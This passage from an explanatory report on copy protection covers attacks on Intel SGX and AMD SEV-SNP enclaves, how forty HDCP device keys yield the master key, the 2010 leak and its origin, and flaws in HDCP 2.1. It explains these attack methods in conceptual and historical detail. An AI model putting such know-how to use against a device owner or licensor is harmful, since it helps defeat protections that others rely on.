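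The original AACS lasted eight months before muslix64 decrypted a film. AACS 2 went much longer without a public account of how to defeat it. In the 2023 talk *Full AACSess*, Batori, one of the SGX.Fail researchers, said that almost no information about AACS 2's algorithms or weaknesses had come out since 2015, largely because software players had to use SGX.

This is good evidence that the enclave protected secrets better than ordinary memory did. It is weaker evidence that the enclave prevented copying, because a company that sells a copying program has a strong reason to keep its method private, as SlySoft did.

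The work also required far more expertise. One hobbyist found the first title keys in 2006, while SGX.Fail had ten authors at six universities. They had to understand an encrypted program whose specification was secret, and they relied on years of earlier research into processor flaws. But they still used an ordinary laptop, and a second group attempting such an attack can reuse much of their work.

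Stand-alone players may have protected their keys better than PCs did. SGX.Fail obtained its AACS 2 keys through a PC program, not from a stand-alone Ultra HD player. But the Chaos Computer Club says people took keys for the original AACS from the PlayStation 3's firmware (its built-in software), so a dedicated device was not automatically safe. If a player's keys never leak, it may have excellent protection, or attackers may have found an easier target.

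### Reading the memory of servers

Intel kept SGX in its server processors and added Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which protects an entire virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a server). AMD's equivalent is SEV-SNP. Cloud customers use these systems to keep their data secret from whoever runs the server.

Intel weakened the encryption in order to protect much more memory. In the server version, the same data stored at the same address always encrypts to the same result, so an observer can recognise repeated values. The older consumer version varied the result with every write. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) notes that the older version resisted such attacks and that Intel dropped it partly for performance reasons.

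In 2025 researchers published three attacks that place a small device between a server's processor and its memory. Underhill (2025) reported in *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* that a team from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Purdue University developed WireTap. KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, which used a device that cost less than 50 euros. TEE.fail extended WireTap's approach to DDR5, the newer type of server memory.

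| Attack | Memory | Equipment | What the researchers reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | up to $1,000 | SGX attestation keys |
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | about $50 | memory protected by SGX and SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | under $1,000 | the Intel key that certifies a machine's SGX and TDX attestation keys; signing keys inside an AMD virtual machine |

In *Poster*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), who carried out the TEE.fail attack, contrasted their budget with an earlier estimate of $170,000. They used second-hand equipment and simple soldering tools to attack an Intel server that had every available security update and full trusted status. With the server's key, they could forge attestation reports for SGX or TDX, and they also passed Nvidia's attestation for AI accelerators while running programs without protection. They again obtained the Secret Network's master secret,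 this time by taking a key directly from its enclave.

After a 2024 attack called BadRAM, Intel and AMD added checks that run when a server starts. The later Battering RAM attack defeats these checks by behaving normally during start-up and interfering afterwards, according to a TU Graz talk announcement, *Past the Perimeter* (2026).

Intel and AMD replied that their products were never meant to withstand someone with physical access. Intel (2025) said that TEE.fail did not change this position. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation. Intel told the TEE.fail researchers that it could not fix the memory encryption in existing processors with new microcode. SecurityWeek reported that Intel responded to Battering RAM by recommending an additional encryption feature on some Xeon processors and better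 physical security.

The companies' position is reasonable for a customer who trusts a cloud provider to lock its data centre. But Chuang and colleagues pointed out that many services use enclaves so that nobody has to trust the operator. The position is even weaker for copy protection, because the person with physical access to a disc player is the one the studio wants to keep away from the keys.

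Intel revoked one genuine attestation key, which the TEE.fail researchers had used in an automated service that produced forged reports. It updated its revocation lists on November 9, 2025, so that anyone checking against the new lists would reject those reports. The update came twelve days after Intel's announcement about the attack, whereas AACS LA had needed a hundred days in 2007.

A company with an old copy of Intel's revocation list still accepts the forged reports, and the researchers' own demonstration tool contained such a copy. Intel knew which key to revoke because the researchers were using it in public. Intel might never revoke a stolen key that someone used quietly.

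### Revoking one chip or the whole design

A flaw in a chip's design affects every chip of that design, so someone who has extracted the secret from one can buy another and do it again, as with set-top players. If revocations came every hundred days, as in 2007, an attacker would need only about four chips a year to stay ahead of them. With faster revocation, the attacker would need more chips but could still use the same method.

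The authority can instead refuse every chip with the flaw, but whether this is practical depends on how many honest owners it shuts out. The Secret Network could reasonably block vulnerable processor types because its developers estimated that only about 4% of registered machines were at risk. The same policy would have excluded most of the PowerDVD customers who could still play the discs.

If software can fix the flaw, the authority can refuse each affected device until its owner installs the update, rather than permanently. This works only if an updated chip can prove that it is not an unpatched one reporting a false version.

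AMD's solution uses a secret root seed in each processor and a hash, a calculation that is easy to do but impractical to reverse. In simplified form, the processor hashes the seed 255 − v times to get the secret for firmware version v, so version 6's secret takes 249 hashes and version 5's takes 250. Hashing version 6's secret once more gives version 5's, but working back from version 5's secret to version 6's is impractical. Someone who breaks into version 5 therefore cannot sign a report as version 6, and customers can reject the old version without rejecting the chip.

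This depends on the root seed staying secret, since every firmware version's secret is derived from it. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the seed from an AMD EPYC Milan processor, the first generation with SEV-SNP, using software alone. Earlier researchers had needed physical access to the chip. With the seed, an attacker can forge a report for any firmware version, including those that fix the flaw used to extract it. AMD cannot change the first code the processor runs at start-up, because that code is fixed at manufacture.

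AMD published a security notice about the first stage of the attack in May 2026. It told the researchers that its expert saw no need for action on the seed extraction, because the attack depended on a flaw AMD had already disclosed. That earlier disclosure does not restore confidence in reports from a Milan chip whose seed someone may already have extracted. Each seed belongs to one processor, so AMD could revoke an individual chip it knew was compromised, but the method would still work on others of the same design.

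Physical attacks are even harder to fix. In September 2026 Sakurai judged it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix and proposed that organisations sign certificates for the individual processors in their own guarded buildings. A customer would then check who looks after a machine as well as what kind of chip it has. If the organisation sold a machine or discovered an attack, it could withdraw the certificate at once, without waiting for the chip's manufacturer. Intel has developed a similar scheme, and according to Chuang and colleagues several blockchain projects are adopting location checks or lists of approved processors. These measures can help a bank or a cloud provider, but not a film studio, because it cannot guard its customers' disc players.

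## Why could forty HDCP devices give away the master key?

In the first version of HDCP, anyone with the secrets of about forty suitable devices could compute the secrets of every other device, including devices that did not exist yet. Cryptographers pointed this out in 2001, nine years before someone posted the master key. In AACS, by contrast, the owners of revoked players gain nothing by pooling their keys, however many players AACS LA revokes.

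### How two devices reach the same total

Each of the forty binary digits in a KSV refers to one of the forty secret numbers in the device at the other end of the cable. When a screen's KSV arrives, the player adds up the twenty of its own secret numbers that correspond to the 1s in that KSV. The screen does the same with its numbers and the player's KSV. Both add modulo 2⁵⁶, keeping only the last 56 binary digits of the total.

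The two devices add up different numbers but get the same result. Digital Content Protection's 2000 specification includes an example with test keys in which the player and the screen both get 5309c7d22fcecc in hexadecimal (base 16).

The screen sends back a 16-bit value that depends on this total. A device with made-up secrets would match it by chance about once in 65,536 attempts, and would then almost certainly fail the next check.

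Felten's *Making and Breaking HDCP Handshakes*, from Princeton CITP, explains the arithmetic with a miniature system in which each device has four secret numbers and each KSV selects two of them.

| Device | Positions its KSV selects | Its secret numbers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | 26, 19, 12, 7 |
| B | 2 and 4 | 13, 13, 22, 5 |
| C | 1 and 3 | 22, 16, 5, 19 |
| D | 2 and 3 | 10, 21, 11, 14 |

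When A connects to B, A adds its second and fourth numbers, 19 + 7, and gets 26. B adds its first and second numbers, 13 + 13, and also gets 26.

The secret numbers in the table all come from one grid, or matrix, that only the authority knows:

```
19    7    3    6
 7   12    9    1
 3    9    2   13
 6    1   13    4
```

To make a device's secret numbers, the authority adds up the rows that the device's KSV selects. A's KSV selects rows 1 and 2, so its first number is 19 + 7, its second is 7 + 12, and so on. A's total with B is therefore the sum of the four entries where rows 1 and 2 cross columns 2 and 4, which are 7, 6, 12 and 1. B's total uses rows 2 and 4 and columns 1 and 2. The matrix is symmetric, so the number in row 2, column 4, for example, is also in row 4, column 2, and B's total adds the same four numbers.

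The real matrix, which is the HDCP master key, has forty rows and forty columns. Each shared total is the sum of 400 of its entries. At 56 bits each, its 1,600 numbers take up only about 11 kB.

The cryptographer Rolf Blom devised this kind of scheme in the early 1980s. It has advantages for consumer electronics. Any two devices can agree on a key without going online or having been in contact before, each stores just 280 bytes of secrets, and the only arithmetic is addition.

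Its weakness was also known from the start. *Key Management in Wireless Sensor Networks Using a Modified Blom Scheme* (2011) describes the general rule. If the authority's secret matrix has t + 1 rows and columns, up to t users can pool their secrets without learning anyone else's key, but larger groups may be able to. Raising t makes the scheme safer but requires more memory in every device. HDCP's matrix has forty rows, so t is at most 39. Withstanding 10,000 colluding devices would require each device to store 10,001 secret numbers, or about 70 kB.

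### Solving for another device's secrets

Suppose the owners of A, B, C and D want the secret numbers of a fifth device, E, whose KSV selects positions 1 and 4. They call the unknown numbers x₁ to x₄.

If E connected to A, it would add its first and second numbers, because A's KSV selects those positions. A would add its own first and fourth numbers, 26 + 7, and get 33. The two totals must match, so x₁ + x₂ = 33. The other three devices supply an equation each:

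- from B, x₂ + x₄ = 18;
- from C, x₁ + x₃ = 41;
- from D, x₂ + x₃ = 24.

Adding the equations from A and C and subtracting the one from D leaves 2x₁ = 50, so x₁ is 25. The other values are then 8, 16 and 10. The owners needed only E's KSV, and every HDCP device gives out its KSV on request. They never had to touch E or connect anything to it.

Combining B, C and D gives the same answer more quickly. B's KSV selects positions 2 and 4, and C's selects 1 and 3. Adding these together and subtracting D's 2 and 3 leaves 1 and 4, which is E's KSV. The secret numbers combine in the same way. E's first number is B's plus C's minus D's, or 13 + 22 − 10 = 25, and the other three are 8, 16 and 10.

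This works for any KSV that can be made by adding and subtracting others. The only remaining KSV in the miniature system selects positions 3 and 4 and equals B plus C minus A. Four devices are therefore enough to compute the secrets of every possible device in that system.

Four devices are enough only if each one's equation adds new information. In Felten's first version of the example, D selected positions 3 and 4. A and D together then covered the same positions as B and C together, so the fourth equation followed from the other three. A reader noticed that the puzzle had no unique solution, and Felten changed D.

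### From forty devices to all of them

Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues presented the general result in *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System* in November 2001. With forty suitable pairs, each consisting of a device's KSV and its secret vector (a list of forty numbers), they could recover a working equivalent of the master key in a few seconds on any desktop computer.

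DCP LLC had not published its method of generating keys, but this secrecy did not help. Crosby and colleagues proved that any method that always gives two devices the same total must be equivalent to using a matrix. This follows from the shortcut above. If one KSV is a combination of others, any device's total with it must be the same combination of that device's totals with the others. The secret vectors must combine in the same way, or the handshake would fail between honest devices.

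In the miniature system, the equation 2x₁ = 50 would have one solution in ordinary arithmetic, but modulo 2⁵⁶ it has two, 25 and 25 + 2⁵⁵, because doubling 2⁵⁵ gives 2⁵⁶, which counts as zero. The second solution adds 2⁵⁵ to all four of E's numbers. This doesn't change any of E's totals, because E always adds two of the numbers at a time and the two extra 2⁵⁵s sum to zero.

In the real system, a device always adds twenty of its forty secrets, modulo 2⁵⁶. Adding 2⁵⁴ to every secret doesn't change the total, because 20 × 2⁵⁴ is a multiple of 2⁵⁶. Each KSV therefore has four secret vectors that work equally well. An attacker cannot tell which of the four DCP LLC would have issued, or exactly which matrix it used, but this doesn't matter because no other device can detect the difference.

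A set of forty KSVs is suitable if every valid KSV is a combination of whole-number multiples of those forty. To test this, an attacker writes the forty KSVs as a 40 × 40 table and computes its determinant, a number that measures how independent the rows are. The set passes if the determinant is divisible by 4 but not by 8.

Crosby and colleagues estimated how often random devices would pass by generating 10,000 sets of each size.

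| Devices | Chance that they include a suitable forty |
|---|---|
| 40 | 29.5% |
| 42 | 77.3% |
| 44 | 94.0% |
| 46 | 98.2% |
| 48 | 99.7% |
| 50 | 99.9% |

The test uses only the KSVs, so an attacker could read the KSVs of fifty televisions, choose a set of forty that passed, and only then start the hard work of extracting their secrets.

### How hard was it to get forty?

Crosby and colleagues wrote that an attacker could get the keys by reverse engineering forty HDCP video programs, breaking open forty devices, or buying key pairs. Under the licence at the time, a manufacturer paid $16,000 for 10,000 key pairs, or $1.60 each, and at that rate forty cost $64. Unless DCP LLC had restricted which KSVs it issued, every licensee that placed such an order received more than enough key pairs to reconstruct the master key.

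Keys have become cheaper since then. Digital Content Protection's *HDCP License Agreement* (2024) sets a fee of $15,000 a year, plus $15,000 for a million key sets (1.5 cents each). The obstacle for a dishonest buyer is the contract, which requires a company to store the keys in a secure place, log who has access to them and name those employees to Digital Content Protection. A company that materially breaches confidentiality owes $1 million.

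One of Felten's readers doubted the attack because only a genuine manufacturer willing to sign such terms could buy keys. But another pointed out that an insider could use the company's keys to make forty new sets and leak those instead. DCP LLC could trace a genuine set to the company that bought it, but it has no record of a forged one.

*Four Simple Cryptographic Attacks on HDCP* (Irwin, 2001) proposed another method that didn't require opening a device. The attacker would record a few seconds of encrypted video whose content they already knew, such as a black screen, then try every possible 56-bit total until one decrypted it correctly. There are about 72 quadrillion possibilities, but people had already broken keys of that length by brute force.

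Each search reveals one total, and forty well-chosen totals reveal one device's secrets. Breaking the whole system would take 40 × 40, or 1,600, searches. On that basis, Irwin expected HDCP to collapse a few years after its release, probably once everyone had committed to it.

He also estimated that an attacker would need about 73 randomly chosen devices on average, which is hard to reconcile with the later simulation, where 44 were nearly always enough. The difference matters little in practice because both numbers are tiny for a system meant for millions of devices.

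### What the revocation list could do

A player checks the devices connected to it, directly or through repeaters, against DCP LLC's revocation list. A repeater, such as a home-cinema amplifier that passes the picture on, has to report the KSVs of everything connected beyond it, so the player can check up to 128 devices through seven levels of repeaters.

Under the 2024 licence, DCP LLC can revoke a KSV if the same secrets turn up in more than one device, if someone has disclosed, lost or stolen them, or if the US National Security Agency, a court or another competent authority requires it. The manufacturer gets fifteen business days' notice, compared with the ninety days AACS manufacturers had in 2007, and can take the dispute to arbitration. DCP LLC cannot revoke a whole model merely because its design breaks the licence rules.

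The player checks whether the screen is genuine, but not the reverse. Irwin noted that someone could therefore record everything a player sends and later play the recording back to the same screen.

The revocation list works well enough against a few copied televisions, but not against someone with the master key, who can keep switching to new KSVs. The format in the 2000 specification has room for about 3.3 million revoked KSVs, or one in every 41,000 valid ones. Even if DCP LLC filled the entire list, a new KSV chosen by the forger would almost always be unlisted.

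A forger does not even need a new KSV. Crosby and colleagues described a "parroting" receiver, which replies to each player with that player's own KSV and computes the matching secrets. The specification did not require players to check for this. To block such a receiver, DCP LLC would have to revoke the KSV of every player it might be connected to. Parroting works only if players and screens get their secrets from the matrix in the same way, and the specification did not make clear whether they do. A forger could instead copy the KSV of a genuine television.

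Revocation also doesn't slow the attack down beforehand. A revoked AACS player's keys are useless for new discs. Revoking an exposed HDCP device can stop people from using it, but an attacker can still use its forty secret numbers to help solve for the matrix. Irwin called the revocation list "virtually useless" for this reason.

In *Apparent HDCP authentication protocol weaknesses*, Crosby (2001) noted that DCP LLC would have to revoke every KSV that could be built from the exposed ones. Once forty suitable devices were exposed, it would have to revoke every KSV. He also suggested, as a fix, issuing no more than 39 KSVs in total.

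### Would signing the KSVs have helped?

DCP LLC could prevent attackers from using invented KSVs by signing the ones it issues. Each device would send its KSV with a certificate, and the other device would check the signature before continuing.

Crosby and colleagues concluded that this repair accomplished very little. An eavesdropper could still read both KSVs as they crossed the cable, compute either device's secrets and decrypt the film. A pirate could still build a recorder that copied a genuine television's certificate and computed the matching secrets. If DCP LLC revoked that television's KSV, the television's owner would lose the picture, and the recorder could copy another television's certificate. Parroting would still work, since the player's certificate is as easy to repeat as its KSV.

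The signature would prove that DCP LLC had issued the KSV, but not that the device presenting it was the one DCP LLC had issued it to. In HDCP, knowledge of the secret vector is supposed to prove that, but anyone with the master key can compute the vector.

Longer vectors would have helped more, because an attacker would have had to collect more devices. But Crosby and colleagues warned that an attacker with enough devices could still eavesdrop, copy devices and avoid the revocation list. DCP LLC could also have issued only KSVs from a restricted family, so that attackers would struggle to find a new valid one. This has the same limits as signing, and attackers might need fewer than forty devices to cover a smaller family.

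A lasting repair had to change the addition. In *HDCP Could Have Been Better* (Princeton CITP, 2006), Felten proposed an established method called offline Diffie–Hellman. One device has a private number a and a public number gᵃ, where g is a fixed public number. The other has b and gᵇ. Each raises the other's public number to the power of its own private number, and both get gᵃᵇ. They calculate modulo a large prime, which makes it impractical to work back from gᵃ to a. An attacker could still write down equations for an unknown device but, as far as anyone knew, had no practical way to solve them.

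This method would also need signatures, because anyone can choose a private number and compute a working public one. Here the signatures would work, because a pirate who copied a television's certificate could not compute its private number. HDCP 2, a later redesign, took a similar approach. According to Cryptography Engineering's *A cryptanalysis of HDCP v2.1* (2012), it replaced the old scheme with standard ciphers and certificates backed by a revocation list.

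### Ten thousand gates

The HDCP designers told Crosby and colleagues that the system had to fit into fewer than 10,000 logic gates, the simplest building blocks of a chip. Standard public-key methods need more. Crosby and colleagues found an RSA design with 18,000 gates and a cipher with 3,000. They allowed 9,000 for everything else and estimated that a secure version would fit into about 30,000 gates.

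Whether the saving was worth it depends on what a gate cost. In Princeton CITP's *HDCP*, Felten estimated that 10,000 gates cost about $100 at the high end and might cost much less. One reader, whose company had built chips of over a million gates for less than $50, could not think of any technology that expensive. At that reader's price, the extra 20,000 gates would have added no more than a dollar to each device. Another reader replied that gates cost closer to Felten's figure when engineers first proposed HDCP, but that anyone designing for a mass market should have expected prices to fall.

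Felten thought the designers had probably known about the weakness and accepted it, although he had no definite proof. The scheme looked to him like Diffie–Hellman with simpler mathematics substituted to save logic gates. Crosby and colleagues thanked Intel and DCP LLC for pointing them to Blom's work, which discusses the danger of colluding users. So someone at one of the two companies knew of that work by the end of 2001, though perhaps only because they had looked into the problem after the attack.

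Felten explained the choice by saying that HDCP existed mainly as "a hook on which to hang lawsuits". The DMCA protects even weak encryption, so a cheap system was enough for studios to sue the makers of unlicensed equipment. He also argued that pirates had easier targets than uncompressed high-definition video, which arrived too fast for any affordable recorder at the time to capture.

Some readers found ordinary corporate confusion more likely. One, an engineer who had worked on several failed security systems, imagined a manager hearing that 30,000 gates would resist attack for three million years and concluding that 10,000 would resist for one million. Either account fits a tight budget, since the manufacturers had to pay for the gates and it was the studios that wanted the protection. But the lawsuit theory better explains why nobody changed the design after the warnings.

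### The warnings of 2001

Crosby posted his first note about the weakness on May 9, 2001, and Irwin's paper followed on August 2. Crosby later counted at least four independent discoveries and described his own as a "20-minute straightforward application of 40-year-old math".

The Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson also found the flaw. On August 15, Ferguson (2001) wrote in *Censorship in action*, "I was just reading it and it broke." He said an experienced computer professional could recover the master key in about two weeks with four computers and fifty HDCP displays.

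Ferguson did not publish his paper. A lawyer had advised him that he might be prosecuted or sued under the DMCA, and he often travelled to the United States. Intel had not threatened him, but US authorities had arrested the Russian programmer Dmitry Sklyarov a month earlier over software that decrypted e-books. Crosby wrote that he did not expect to analyse any more such systems while the DMCA remained in its current form.

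The flaw was already public through Crosby's and Irwin's accounts, even though the law may have silenced Ferguson. DCP LLC could have used either account to fix HDCP while few devices had it. Ferguson predicted that the industry would instead build HDCP into every device, and that someone would then repeat his work and put the master key on the internet. By April 2006, Felten saw no sign that the studios had changed their plans, and he thought the key was virtually certain to come out within a few years.

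## How was the HDCP master key obtained in 2010, and what did its publication change?

In September 2010 an anonymous post appeared on Pastebin, a text-sharing website, under the heading "HDCP MASTER KEY (MIRROR THIS TEXT!)". It contained 1,600 numbers and brief instructions for turning them into working keys for any player or screen. TechSpot reported that the news spread through a link on Twitter. Felten's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak*, published by Princeton CITP, gives the day of the post as Monday (September 13), while Fox News' *HDTV Code Crack Is Real, Intel Confirms* gives it as Tuesday.

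The key was 22,400 hexadecimal digits long, compared with 32 for 09 F9, so it was too long for a headline or a song. The Pastebin page was still up when TechSpot reported Intel's reaction.

Intel confirmed on Thursday that the key was real. Its spokesman, Tom Waldrop, told Fox News that the company had derived device keys from the published numbers and found that they worked with keys it had issued. According to TechSpot, Intel did not know who had posted the numbers or how that person had obtained them. Someone could have stolen the key from DCP LLC or computed it from about forty devices. Crosby and colleagues had said nine years earlier that such a computation was possible.

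Intel's test could not show whether the key was stolen or computed, because either would work equally well. Comparing the published key with DCP LLC's own copy would have been more informative, because device keys alone do not determine every digit of the matrix. An exact match would have pointed to theft. A mismatch would have suggested that someone had computed the key, although a thief could have altered a stolen copy to make it look computed. Intel does not seem to have published such a comparison.

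### The answer in 2024

On December 28, 2024, two hackers using the names Segher and Wanda said at 38C3, the annual congress of the Chaos Computer Club, that they had computed the key. Segher belongs to the group fail0verflow and had also worked out private keys for Sony's PlayStation 3.

The first HDCP keys came from manufacturers' firmware updates, which are files for updating a device's built-in software. Segher and Wanda (2024) recalled in *The Master Key* that Segher found a KSV and its forty secrets in one such update. Other updates contained more, for a total of seven to nine sets, all obtained without opening a device.

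They still needed more than thirty sets of keys. They considered buying many Mac laptops, but could not easily get the keys out of them. Meanwhile, Wanda was studying Nvidia graphics chips for Nouveau, a project to write a free driver for them. Wanda had come across a small processor that decrypted the card's HDCP keys when the computer started and passed them to the part of the chip that drives the display.

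Each card had its own HDCP keys, which Nvidia had encrypted before storing them on the card, but the same key decrypted them on every card. Nvidia kept this key in a part of the chip that ordinary programs could use but were not supposed to read, and design flaws let Segher and Wanda discover it indirectly. They could then decrypt the HDCP keys of any card with the same chip.

Only one cheap graphics chip and two motherboard chips with built-in graphics had the flaws. Nvidia had fixed the flaws in a later version before Wanda looked at the design. The fix could not protect HDCP while shops were still selling the older cards, because the master key is the same no matter which devices someone computes it from.

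A friend known as Bushing bought about 45 of the cards from Newegg, an online shop. The group made a profit when they returned them, because Newegg refunded the current price, which had gone up.

Together with the firmware updates, the cards gave them between 52 and 54 sets of keys. By Crosby and colleagues' estimates, that many were almost certain to include a suitable forty. They had spent most of their effort on Nvidia's key storage, and the linear algebra was easy by comparison.

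Segher worried that the published matrix might reveal which devices they had used. Many different matrices give every device the same totals. For example, adding 2⁵² to all 1,600 entries changes none of the totals, because each is the sum of 400 entries, and 400 × 2⁵² is a multiple of 2⁵⁶. Segher therefore filled the undetermined part of the matrix with random numbers. If DCP LLC could have identified the forty sets, it might have traced them to Nvidia's cards and perhaps to a customer who had bought 45 cards.

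They offered the key to WikiLeaks, which declined because publishing it was not really its mission. They then posted it on Pastebin and, according to Segher and Wanda's summary of the talk, waited to see what Intel and the rest of the world would do.

This is the authors' own account, given fourteen years later, but it is credible because it contains technical details that anyone with one of the old cards could check, and it agrees with the mathematics published in 2001. It also means that DCP LLC may have kept its own copy of the master key secret, since the key was recovered from devices it had licensed.

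### What Intel had left

Revoking the cards and firmware keys that Segher and Wanda had used would not have helped DCP LLC, since anyone could now make keys with new KSVs. Felten wrote that HDCP had lost both of its protections, against eavesdropping on the cable and against unlicensed devices.

The instructions on Pastebin also settled an open question about the "parroting" receiver, which answers each player with the player's own KSV. Players get their secrets from the rows of the matrix and screens get theirs from its columns, but anyone with the whole matrix can compute either kind of secret for any KSV, so this difference does not stop a forger.

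DCP LLC could not simply switch to a new matrix either, because devices with secrets from the new matrix could not connect to older devices. Some of Felten's readers expected the industry to release an incompatible replacement and make everyone buy new equipment. Others pointed out that cable and satellite companies had committed to set-top boxes for ten years or more and were unlikely to recall them.

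Intel therefore relied on its licensees and the law rather than on secrecy. It told CNET, in remarks quoted by TechSpot, that several hundred licensees would go on using HDCP and that the DMCA gave it legal remedies against any device that used the leaked key. Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak* reported that Intel was ready to use those remedies. Digital Content Protection LLC, the HDCP licensor, can also enforce its contracts. Its *A Note about Licensing and Compliance* warns manufacturers that breaking its rules can lead to legal action from the licensor and participating content companies.

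Waldrop also argued that the key was hard to use. He said a pirate would have to make a computer chip and build it into a device, not just write a program, and that this would take a lot of work and money. A commenter on *Master HDCP Key Cracked* (Schneier, 2010) also thought that posing as a licensed device would take some custom hardware.

Hardware was still needed to connect to the cable and keep up with uncompressed high-definition video, which carries about three billion bits a second at 60 frames a second. But nobody had to manufacture a chip, because engineers can buy a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure, and load an HDCP design onto it.

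### Two devices on the cable

Two groups did this within about a year. Benno Lomb and Tim Güneysu, at Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, built an interceptor for about $250 using an ordinary FPGA board. It sat between a Blu-ray player and a television and decrypted the video while both devices behaved as if connected directly. Güneysu did not expect it to interest pirates much, because they had easier ways to copy a film.

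The American hardware engineer Andrew Huang, known as bunnie, wanted to make a product that people could legally sell. His device, the NeTV, could display viewers' Twitter comments across the bottom of a live political debate. bunnie (2011), in *Implementation of MITM Attack on HDCP-Secured Links*, explained how it did this without decrypting the programme:

1. The NeTV sits between the player and the screen and reads the KSVs they exchange.
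2. It uses the master key to compute the number the two devices share.
3. It then sets its own copy of the HDCP cipher to the same state as theirs and keeps it in step.
4. Wherever the viewer wants a comment to appear, it replaces the player's encrypted pixel with an encrypted pixel of its own. The rest of the picture passes through unchanged.

The screen decrypts all the pixels alike and does not detect the change, because HDCP does not check whether someone has altered the picture. Huang thought this was deliberate. Video cables introduce many errors, and a viewer is unlikely to notice even one wrong bit in 10,000. A strict check would reject such pictures, so manufacturers would have needed better cables or error correction.

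Huang also had a legal aim. AACS LA had treated 09 F9 as a circumvention tool under the DMCA, and the same argument could apply to the HDCP master key. Huang argued that the NeTV did not circumvent anything, because it never decrypted anyone's video, and that it gave the master key a lawful commercial use. He also designed the device to work only when connected to a genuine player and screen, whose owner had already paid for an HDCP link.

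The argument is reasonable for the NeTV as Huang built it, but less convincing for the master key in general. To encrypt a replacement pixel, the device must compute the same string of bits that would decrypt the original pixel. Huang chose not to decrypt the original pixels, but he published the complete design, so somebody else could add that step.

### Security, or control of the market?

Felten expected the leak to have little effect on consumers. He wrote that large manufacturers would keep buying licences because HDCP had been "less a security system than a tool for shaping the consumer electronics market".

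The NeTV, which shows comments over a television programme, is a good example of what he meant. It copies nothing, but a licensed device would normally have to decrypt the picture to add the comments. Huang wrote that DCP LLC was generally reluctant to allow such products because it feared that someone would turn them into recorders. A manufacturer that went ahead without permission risked having its keys revoked. HDCP had therefore kept a harmless product off the market while doing little to stop film piracy.

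The cost of entry had a similar effect. One of Felten's readers, who described himself as an HDMI developer, put it at $15,000 for a licence to HDMI (the usual video connection), $15,000 for HDCP keys and $100,000 for compliance tests. He said this was too much for a small company with a new idea. Other readers thought Chinese manufacturers could now skip the fees and undercut everyone else. Intel's calm response also supports Felten, since the company expected licensees to stay even though the secret they were paying for was public.

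DCP LLC wanted encryption that worked, not just a reason for studios to sue. The old version of HDCP was enough for lawsuits, because the DMCA protects weak encryption too, but DCP LLC published a much stronger version, HDCP 2.0, on October 23, 2008, almost two years before the leak. It may have acted on the warnings of 2001, or it may have been more immediately concerned with wireless signals, which anyone nearby can pick up. HDCP 2 was designed to work over wireless and internet connections as well as cables.

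HDCP 2 also preserves the licensing body's control. Every device contains the same secret 128-bit number, called the global constant, which DCP LLC gives only to licensed manufacturers. Players and screens need both this constant and a key they agree on for each session to encrypt and decrypt video. The session key keeps eavesdroppers out, so the constant's most obvious use is to keep out manufacturers without a licence. If someone published the constant, DCP LLC could not replace it without cutting off existing devices. But the constant alone would not decrypt anyone's video, so publishing it would do far less damage than publishing the old master key.

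### How HDCP 2 works

HDCP 2 no longer uses the matrix. Each screen has its own key pair for RSA, a widely used public-key method, and a certificate signed by Digital Content Protection LLC that contains the screen's public key and a 40-bit identifier. The company's *HDCP Interface Independent Adaptation Specification* (2012) describes what happens when a player connects to a new screen.

The player checks the signature on the certificate and looks for the screen's identifier on the revocation list. It then chooses a random 128-bit number, encrypts it with the screen's public key and sends it to the screen. Only the genuine screen can decrypt the number, and it must prove within one second that it has. The specification calls this number a "Master Key", but it belongs to a single pair of devices, so "pairing key" is a clearer name. The two devices use it to protect the session key, which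 encrypts the video.

Someone who extracts the private keys of forty or more screens can't use them to work out another screen's key. Revocation becomes useful again, because a pirate can use copies of an extracted key only until DCP LLC revokes its identifier, and can't make a certificate for a new identifier. The whole system still depends on the secrecy of the private key DCP LLC uses to sign certificates, but no player or screen has to contain that key.

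Players do not have certificates, so a screen cannot verify that a player is genuine. This contributed to the more serious of two flaws that the cryptographer Matthew Green found in HDCP 2.1. In *Reposted*, Green (2012) showed that someone who had recorded a session could recover its pairing key and decrypt the film.

The flaw was in how a player and screen reconnect. Public-key calculations are slow, so the devices reuse their pairing key the next time they connect. Some screens have no safe place to store this key, so they encrypt it with an internal key and give the result to the player to keep. In version 2.1, the screen encrypted the pairing key by combining it with a mask, a string of bits that depended only on the internal key and a random number sent by the player.

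An attacker could pose as a player and send the same random number again, so that the screen would produce the same mask. The attacker then submitted the encrypted pairing key from the recorded session as if it were a new pairing key. The screen applied the mask a second time, which cancelled it out:

(pairing key ⊕ mask) ⊕ mask = pairing key.

The screen then sent the attacker the original pairing key. Martin Kaiser confirmed the problem on a Samsung television and a Galaxy S II phone.

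The other flaw was in the distance test, which requires a screen to answer the player within seven milliseconds so that people can't relay films over the internet. Slow screens may use a second form of the test, which lets them compute the answer before the timer starts. Green found that an attacker between the devices could make the player run the slow form and the screen run the fast one. The attacker could then get the answer from a screen in China before the timer started and give it to a player in New York on time. Alon Ziv of Discretix had found this flaw earlier. Green considered it much less important, and called the distance test "a stupid feature anyway".

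DCP LLC corrected both flaws in version 2.2. The mask now also depends on a random number that the screen chooses, so an attacker cannot make the screen reuse a mask. The two forms of the distance test now have different answers. Green had taken his post down to give manufacturers time to fix their products. When he republished it on August 27, 2012, three weeks after the original, version 2.2 was already out. In 2001, by contrast, DCP LLC received warnings about a worse flaw but did not change the design.

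The corrections applied only to new devices. Version 2.2 devices must still work with version 2.0 and 2.1 devices, and the specification also allows converters between HDCP 2 and HDCP 1.x. A converter lets someone with a new player keep an old television, but it sends the film to the television under HDCP 1.x, where anyone with the published master key can decrypt it or connect a forged screen.

A studio can avoid this by requiring the newer version, as the rules for playing Ultra HD Blu-ray discs on a PC did with HDCP 2.2. That protects the film but disadvantages customers with older screens. As long as studios allow conversion for other films, the 2010 key remains useful to pirates.

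### Keys of 1,024 bits

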